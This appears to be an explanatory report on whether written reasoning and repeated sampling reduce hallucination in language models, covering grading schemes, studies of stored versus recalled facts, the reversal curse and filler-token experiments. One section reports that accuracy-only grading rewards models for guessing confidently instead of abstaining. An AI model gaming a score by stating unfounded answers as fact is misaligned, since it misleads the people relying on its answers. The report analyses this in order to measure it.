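# Do chain-of-thought and repeated sampling reduce hallucination, and where do they fail?

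## Hallucination, written reasoning and repeated sampling: the basic terms

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Two common remedies need nothing beyond the model. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, or it can answer the same question several times so that a person or program can compare the answers. Both remedies take extra computing time and correct only some errors.

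*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, illustrates its grading with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is wrong. An answer like "25" gets an in-between grade because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a table, that counts as an abstention. The wrong answer "28.0" has the same form as "24.8", and a reader who does not already know the figure cannot tell which is correct.

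Definitions of hallucination vary a little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as plausible falsehoods and notes that it has little in common with hallucination in human perception. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes fluent text that no outside evidence supports. This report defines hallucination as a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. The definition includes unfounded statements because a guess can be correct by luck. A model that answers "September 10" for a birthday that was not in its training data will be right about once in 365 tries, and a test will mark that answer correct. Test scores count only wrong answers, so they slightly understate hallucination as defined here.

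Jackson and colleagues ask the coke question closed-book, meaning that the model has no search engine or documents and must answer from what it learned in training. The model answered "28.0" even though their instructions told it to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining is better than being wrong. Many chatbots can search the web in ordinary use, which is often the better way to get a question like this one right, but closed-book tests show what a model can do without new information.

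### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

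where each factor is the chance of the next token given everything before it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answering the coke question gives "24" a probability of 60% as its next token, "28" 30% and "26" 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, and repeated runs give practically the same text. At ordinary settings, the same unchanged model can answer "24.8" in one run and "28.0" in another.

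The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. If it samples "28", the text that follows, including any explanation, will probably be consistent with 28. The model cannot erase the figure, but it can write afterwards that it was a mistake. Because each token depends on the earlier text, useful text placed before the answer can also make the right answer more likely.

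A model's facts are stored in its weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training adjusts as the model learns to predict text. The model has no table to look up coal coke in, so if it has the figure, it has it as a tendency to continue certain texts with "24.8". The weights stay fixed while the model answers. They may encode a fact that the model still fails to produce when asked, or the fact may be missing altogether. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives a reason why answers so often have the right form but the wrong content. Spelling and matching parentheses follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, whereas a pet's birthday can't be predicted from patterns in language.

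### Writing before answering, and answering more than once

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, or showing it examples of problems worked that way. Kalai and colleagues report a failure of the kind this technique is meant to fix. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The instruction prevented the model from writing any intermediate steps. With a chain of thought, it could first write the word out letter by letter, then use that text to compute the total.

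To build a thinking mode, developers train a model, typically by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long stretch of reasoning before each answer without being asked. The user often sees only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it, and can usually choose how much effort the model spends. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements from a firm that tests models, reports a wait of about 230 seconds before the first token of the answer at maximum effort, and an output speed of 103 tokens a second. If the model writes its reasoning at the same speed, it produces well over 20,000 tokens before the answer begins. "Written reasoning" covers both this trained reasoning and the prompted kind.

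Repeated sampling runs the same prompt several times. Each run is separate, and the answers differ because the model's output is sampled at random. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the date was known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Self-consistency voting returns the most common answer from a set of samples. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and a large difference is a warning sign of hallucination. Alansari and Luqman classify both voting and chain-of-thought prompting as reasoning-based remedies for hallucination. People often combine the two by sampling several chains of thought and voting on the final answers.

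### Two measures with one name

To say whether any of this reduces hallucination, one needs a rate, and two different ones go by the name "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. With c for correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions:

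- wrong answers out of all questions: i / (c + p + i + a)
- wrong answers out of those not answered correctly: i / (p + i + a)

For example, a hypothetical model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, answer 10 incorrectly and abstain on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions (10 of 100), but 25% of the questions it did not get right (10 of 40). The first rate measures how often the model answers falsely across the whole test, and the second measures how often it answers falsely when it fails to answer correctly.

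Now let the same model become bolder and guess on questions it used to pass on, with one guess in three coming out right.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 25% |
| Guesses on half of the rest | 65 | 20 | 15 | 20% | 57% |
| Guesses on everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while the number of false answers triples. The model has learned nothing new, and the only change is in its answer rate, the share of questions it attempts. In the last column, a model that never abstains and never gives a partial answer scores 100% if it makes any error at all, even if it gets 99 out of 100 questions right.

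Real models show the same trade-off. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first for its 2 extra points of accuracy, despite its 49 extra points of error. The trade-off persists in newer and much stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the error bars.

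Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading pushes models towards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance p of being right has an expected score of p. An abstention scores zero, so guessing is always the better choice. The index that Jackson and colleagues built subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess then has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong. The bolder model in the table, whose guesses have a one-in-three chance of being right, would fall from 50 to 40 on that index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still rank well by abstaining on everything. It would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

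The current results on the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show how far the two rates can diverge. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest figure on this second measure, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model with few facts can still have a low rate on this measure if it declines to answer where it lacks them.

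The ambiguity matters for reasoning because models with thinking modes have differed in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning let them notice when they lacked the answer. But OpenAI found in 2025 that a later model, o3, made more claims overall than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and so made both more accurate and more false ones. According to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), accuracy rose from 47% to 59% and the hallucination rate from 16% to 33%. If that rate is out of all questions, false answers roughly doubled. If it is out of questions not answered correctly, they rose from about 8% of all questions to about 14%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training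 in many other ways. A fair test has to switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

### What counts as a correction

Here, "using the model harder" means only having the model generate more text, with the same weights and the same question, either before its answer or in parallel runs. The model gets no search results, documents, hints from a person or help from a second, better-informed model.

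Under those conditions a wrong answer can become a right one, an abstention, or a different wrong answer. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention often helps the person asking, but it does not give them the right answer. If the cautious model in the table turned all 10 of its errors into abstentions, both hallucination rates would drop to zero, but it would still answer only 60 questions correctly. A falling rate by itself therefore does not show that a model has recovered any facts, and the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions have to be considered together.

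The question is which errors a model can correct by reasoning at greater length or sampling more answers, without new information. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK looks like a good candidate, since the prompt contains everything needed for the count. The heating value of coke is a less clear case, because it depends on whether "24.8" is stored in the model's weights. Kalai's birthday may be in neither the prompt nor the weights, and then it is hard to see how the model could answer correctly except by luck.

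## When an answer is in the model

An accuracy test marks the answer "28.0" to the coke question wrong whether or not the model has stored the correct figure. But reasoning or sampling can help the model recall the figure only if its weights contain it.

When someone asks a closed-book question, the model may be in any of these five situations:

- It has encoded the fact and readily recalls it. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.
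- It has encoded the fact but does not recall it. The same GPT-4 could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.
- It has not encoded the fact but can derive it. A model that has the birth years of Marie Curie (1867) and Albert Einstein (1879) can work out who was older, even if no text in its training data compared them.
- The fact is missing. A model whose training data end in June cannot have stored the winner of an election in November.
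- It has learned a falsehood as if it were true. If most of the texts in its training data repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model will probably repeat it too.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the Tom Cruise examples and also notes that a model can learn a myth because training teaches it to predict what people would write, even if it is false. In the Great Wall case, the model accurately recalls a false claim it learned in training.

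### Encoding and knowing

Nobody can read a list of facts off a model's weights, and the weights of many of the strongest models are private. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines both storage and recall by what a model does when prompted.

In their scheme, a fact links two things in the order a source text names them. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money says three former members of Friends Again formed the band with bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the later item, here Paterson, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one, here Love and Money.

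The model answers each question q eight times at temperature 1, and another model grades the answers. The question grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and abstentions drop out, so three correct answers, one incorrect, two partly correct and two abstentions give 3/4, or 0.75. One correct answer and seven abstentions would give a perfect 1, which seems generous, but fewer than 5% of answers fell into the ungraded categories.

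A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that restore the original context. In one task, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before the answer. The article on Love and Money, for example, stops after "along with bassist". The other task gives the same opening but ends with the direct question, because a model trained for chat may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact. Calderon and colleagues turn off written reasoning for both tasks, so that a model has less chance to work out an answer it has not stored.

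A model *knows* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions about it. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each direction comes once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in more natural wording. Here the model may use written reasoning or not, and Calderon and colleagues measure both. The results sort each fact into one of five knowledge profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without written reasoning | Known with it |
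|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The remaining combination, a fact that a model knows without reasoning but does not encode, occurred less than 0.5% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues attributed it to noise.

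These profiles do not exactly match the five situations above. "Inference without encoding" covers educated guesses as well as derivable facts. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that has not stored where Oasis played their first gig, but has stored that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. From these facts it correctly answers "the Boardwalk". The same steps would give the same answer, wrongly, for a Manchester band that played its first gig somewhere else. Learned falsehoods have no profile of their own. If a model completes the Wikipedia passage with a myth, the error would count as an encoding failure. If it completes the passage correctly but repeats the myth elsewhere, the error would count as a recall failure.

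### What the models had stored

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to apply these definitions. It has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four closed-book questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. An automated pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the facts from the summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. It kept a fact only if the text before the answer allowed a single completion that was hard to guess and unlikely to change. It then wrote the questions, used Google Search to look for alternative answers, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed. The researchers reviewed the most suspicious facts by hand and discarded fewer than 2%.

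Thirteen models, each run with and without written reasoning, produced more than four million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of a sample. The table shows some of the results without written reasoning, as percentages of all facts. The last three rows are models of different sizes from one family, labeled by their number of weights in billions.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Encoded but not recalled directly |
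|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.4 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, encode 95–98% of the facts in this benchmark but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. Most of their failures are therefore failures of recall, and written reasoning corrects many of them.

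Larger models seem to store more facts and also recall more of what they store. In Calderon and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 1B recalls about 6% of the facts it encodes (0.9 out of 14.3), while Gemma 3 27B recalls about 47%. The largest models still fail to recall many facts they encode, but this is milder than what Calderon and colleagues also conclude, that making a model larger adds to what it stores without necessarily improving what it can recall.

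A fact's popularity affects whether a model recalls it much more than whether the model stores it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates gives direct recall of about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. Facts that the model did not encode account for only about 3 points of that 24-point gap. Earlier researchers mostly attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage. On this evidence, that explanation no longer fits the strongest models, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

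### The reversal curse

Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse when questions were reversed. GPT-5, for example, recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions are direct and 74% when they are reversed.

Berglund and colleagues named this effect the reversal curse. They demonstrated it by fine-tuning GPT-3 (continuing its training) on a small set of statements about invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". When the statements put the description first, GPT-3 named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the set, so drawing more samples would not have favoured it.

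The effect was weaker with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. GPT-4 easily infers that B is A when the prompt contains the statement "A is B", so faulty logic doesn't explain the failure.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, and attributes this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may well appear in only one order.

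Calderon and colleagues think that such a model has also stored the reverse fact. When they offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about the same for the other four. In their view, a model that can pick out the right answer must have the association in both directions and only has difficulty producing the answer unaided.

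There is another explanation, though. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same sort of invented facts and tried both kinds of question:

| Order in training | Task | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Give the name from the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Give the name from the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

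The top row fits what Calderon and colleagues found. The bottom row is stranger, because models that could answer the open question almost perfectly fell to about chance (25%) when given answer options. When Lin and colleagues prompted the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always began with a name. One wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", although the composer in its training text was Uriah Hawthorne.

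The models seem to take a name from the options and recall what usually follows it. This works only for facts learned with the name first. It could also explain the WikiProfile result, because the answer to a reverse question there is always the item that comes first in the source text. For example, a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can recall forwards from the band to Bobby Paterson, without needing a link from Paterson back to the band.

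Experiments on small models support the same conclusion. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-token training gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts in four datasets. Accuracy rose only when the training also required the model to predict the first item from the second. Even then, the model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained very different, which suggests that it stored them separately. Their largest model had four billion weights, and they could not rule out a more complicated link between the two.

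If large models store facts in this way too, a model trained on a fact in only one order has no reverse entry to recall. It could still find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother until the name matched, which is closer to derivation than to recall. Calderon and colleagues would still class a failure to name him as a recall failure, because both of their encoding tasks use only the forward order.

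### Rewording the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues sort errors by a different test. They reword the question, vary the instructions and change the randomness of the sampling, without adding any hints, and see whether the correct answer ever appears. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation and suppose that the memory is absent or inaccessible. If the model is wrong every time but expresses doubt at least once, they put the error in a separate category. If at least one attempt succeeds, they call the error a semantic illusion, a name that comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

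Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and on SimpleQA. With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% showed uncertainty. When an added instruction invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure, semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%, but confabulations fell to 4% and uncertainty rose to 32%. So in most of the cases that had looked like confident invention, the model would express doubt at least once if an instruction allowed it to.

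A semantic illusion is roughly a recall failure that rewording can fix. Confabulation is broader than its definition first suggests, because it can include missing facts, encoded facts that none of the rewordings retrieved, and learned falsehoods, which a model would also repeat with confidence however the question is worded. Kim and colleagues partly accept this, treating the confabulation rate as an upper bound on what a model cannot access, since a further rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

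Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, even though the latter found no effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. Calderon and colleagues compared two wordings over thousands of facts, so gains on some facts could have cancelled out losses on others. Kim and colleagues looked at individual errors and counted a success if any of many wordings worked. They also used smaller models, which may be more sensitive to wording.

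### Limits of the definitions

The 95–98% figure applies to facts that the models were likely to have stored. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers probably give it priority in training, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other sources. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia page summaries, so the results are not evidence that a model has stored 95% of facts as obscure as the heating value of coke or Adam Kalai's birthday.

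The definitions also set a lower bar for encoding than for knowing, because a model must pass only one task out of two to encode a fact but four out of four to know it. Suppose that a model had a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the Wikipedia context, and that each result was independent of the others. It would then encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even with no special difficulty in recall. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the effect must be smaller, but some of the gap between encoding and recall probably comes from these different pass requirements. They would also exaggerate the difference between rare and popular facts. GPT-5 fails on 17% of its encoded facts if only the direct questions count, about half its failure rate when all four tasks count. The reversal experiments don't have this weakness, because they compare one direction (96.7%) with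 the other (0.1%).

A failed test does not prove that a fact is absent. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a different definition, by which a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above wrong ones:

K = (correct–wrong pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

If a question has two acceptable wordings of the answer and three wrong answers, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A model that ranks the wrong answer higher in one of these pairs scores 5/6. The ranking can use either the model's probability of writing each answer or the model's internal activity, which Gekhman and colleagues read with a simple classifier trained on other questions.

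"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, with 1,000 samples per question. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the output probabilities did, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one although it had never come up in the 1,000 samples. Some of those rankings could be luck, especially where there were few wrong answers to beat, but it is hard to dismiss them all. A person who saw only the samples for such a question would conclude that the model lacked the fact.

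The opposite mistake is to take a lucky guess for knowledge. Kim and colleagues' test is vulnerable to this because it requires only one success. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. For the typical semantic illusion in their data, only 13–17% of 30 rewordings produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't hint at the answer, but this check does not rule out lucky guesses.

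Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the graded answers to be correct. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right would meet that threshold on about one question in 65,000 if its eight answers were independent. But if it makes the same guess every time, eight answers provide no more evidence than one. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for an Olympic host city will get 1900 right all eight times. Requiring success on the reverse questions as well gives some protection against this.

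A cue in the prompt can also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know, and the Wikipedia passages in the encoding tasks are long cues. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a very short cue, the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 open models, supplying it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. As they point out, a model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having stored the fact.

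To separate recall from guessing, the researchers paired questions that called for the same type of answer and swapped the cues. A question about an Olympic host might get the "P" of Paris in one run and the "L" of London in another. They chose pairs for which the model had given both openings similar probability beforehand. If the cue only narrowed down a guess, the model should continue either opening with about equal confidence. The four models tested this way continued the correct opening more confidently in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance. So at least some of the corrected errors involved facts the model had stored.

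That preference was rarely enough to find the answer without help. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters for each answer and keep the candidate in which it was most confident. For two-thirds of the questions, one of the candidates was correct, but the search helped little because the model was usually more confident in the wrong answer it had started with.

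## How written reasoning recovers facts the model has stored

Writing before answering helps with a question like "Who is the mother of the actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun*?" The model needs two facts: Tom Cruise played Maverick, and Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. If it has to answer at once, it must find the first fact and use it to look up the second before it writes anything. Reasoning in writing lets it write "Tom Cruise" first. It then only has to recall who Tom Cruise's mother is, which GPT-4 could already do in 2023.

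Researchers call questions that combine several facts multi-hop, and questions about one fact single-hop. Theory supports the idea that writing makes multi-hop questions easier. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) finds that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needs extra capacity to answer multi-hop questions directly, but needs only as much as for single-hop questions if it writes out the intermediate steps.

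Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, cite Press and colleagues (2023) for this older explanation, but found that it accounts for little of the benefit on ordinary factual questions. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 903 of them labelled single-hop. They found no sign that written reasoning helped more with the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than with the others. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data did not establish that it helped with these complex questions at all. The set has few complex questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. But reasoning also helped with the simple questions, which have no steps to split up, and that benefit needs another explanation.

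### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can switch written reasoning on and off. The weights are the same in both settings, so the stored facts are too. Their second test used 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "Who is [X] married to?" They chose four templates with many possible answers to make lucky guesses rare.

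For each question they drew 100 answers with reasoning and 100 without, and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the n answers drawn are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. For a question with 3 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is about 27% and pass@100 is 100%. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

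Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. The models without reasoning did not catch up within 100 samples, although they would have if reasoning only made likely answers more likely. Reasoning therefore seems to bring up some answers that the same model would hardly ever give without it. This agrees with the hidden-knowledge experiments in *Inside-Out*, where even 1,000 samples missed some answers that the models seemed to have stored.

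A high pass@100 is of limited use to someone asking a question, because it doesn't tell them which of the 100 answers is right. The improvement in a single answer was real but often smaller. To sum up each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of k up to 100, weighting each value by k:

Ω = [ Σ k · (on(k) − off(k)) / off(k) ] / Σ k

Here on(k) and off(k) are pass@k with and without reasoning. About three-quarters of the weight falls on values of k above 50, so Ω mostly reflects results at large k. Ω was higher for weaker models, and Gekhman and colleagues infer that weaker models have more stored knowledge that they cannot reach directly. Some of this pattern may be arithmetic, though, because a gain of 5 percentage points is a 50% improvement on a score of 10% but a 10% improvement on 50%.

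### Extra computation before the answer

Reasoning might help regardless of its content, because each token gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect a computational buffer. To test it, they replaced the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for each question with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

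The filler raised accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Part of this gain could come from turning on thinking mode, if training has made the model more accurate in that mode regardless of the text it contains. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tested a single "Let me think." with thinking mode on. The long filler did consistently better than this short one, and the two differed only in the amount of text.

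One test question was in what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search, which it could not do. It also answered 2018 after long filler, but gave a wrong year after one "Let me think." A correct answer to a single question could be luck, especially when the two answers are only a year apart, so the averages are better evidence.

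Meaningless filler text can help because it gives the model hundreds of extra positions at which to process the question before it produces the answer. A transformer passes each token through the same fixed stack of layers, and later positions can use the results from earlier ones. Filler can help only if it comes after the question, because the computation at each position uses only the text up to that point.

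*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) confirms that the order matters, because filler between the question and the answer helped some models but filler before the question did not. On a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them, counting from 1 to 50 before the answer raised a Kimi model's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. Qwen 3 480B did not improve on this task, so not every large model benefits.

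On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved pass@k up to about 2,048 tokens, but pass@k then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. No length of filler worked as well as the model's real reasoning.

For single answers, however, filler alone did nearly as well as real reasoning. With real reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 27.9% of 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9% of 961 of those from EntityQuestions. With filler, it scored 26.2% and 55.4%. The question sets are not quite identical, but filler seems to account for well over half of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues credit most of that gain to the content of the reasoning, but they base this conclusion on pass@k, and it looks less secure for a person who asks once and gets one answer.

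### Related facts as cues

Before answering, Gemini 2.5 Flash often listed candidate answers, recalled facts related to the question or described a search it would run. It rarely wrote out a deduction. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts acted as cues, much as thinking about one thing helps a person remember another. They call this factual priming.

To test it, they used a second model to extract every statement of fact from each trace (the text of the model's reasoning). They deleted facts that only repeated the question. To avoid giving away the solution, they also deleted facts that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its own trace with reasoning on. In control runs, they gave it meaningless text of similar length.

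The facts worked considerably better than the meaningless text in both setups, so extra computation can't be the whole explanation. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts worked as well as the full trace it came from.

Their example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?"

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash worked from | Its answer |
|---|---|
| The question, reasoning off | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
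| The question, reasoning on | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| The question and the extracted facts, reasoning off | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| The question and meaningless text, reasoning off | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah (the seventh king) |

The model had listed all ten kings in order in its reasoning. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth but kept the nine kings before him, ending with his father, Mahendra. An ordered list of the kings up to Mahendra probably resembles the texts from which the model learned the succession, where Birendra's name comes next. The model in effect gave itself the original context, much as the encoding tasks in WikiProfile supply it.

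The example does not isolate recall, because listing the kings also helps the model count to the tenth. Most of the test questions have no such intermediate step. A more general concern is that the facts might hint at the answer, since the main filter allowed a fact to mention the answer as long as it did not connect it to the question. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but stayed well above that of the meaningless text.

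### Which errors reasoning corrects

If reasoning works by helping a model find facts it has stored, it should help much less with facts the model has not stored. Calderon and colleagues could check this because they had already sorted the facts in WikiProfile by whether each model encoded them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not recall directly. With reasoning, the same models correctly answered only about 5–20% of questions about facts they had not encoded.

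The table gives rates for six of the models Calderon and colleagues tested, calculated from the share of facts in each knowledge profile. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no trained thinking mode, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

| Model | Type of reasoning | Recovered, of encoded facts not recalled directly | Known with reasoning, of facts not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | trained | 64% | 17% |
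| Gemini 3 Pro | trained | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | trained | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | trained | 42% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | prompted | 21% | 2% |

The last column is based on few facts for the strongest models, since GPT-5 failed to encode only about 100 of the 2,150 facts and Gemini 3 Pro only about 40. But the difference between the two columns is large for every model.

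Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Reasoning could help with reverse questions even if a model has stored a fact in only one direction, because writing lets the model search through candidates, as it might when asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

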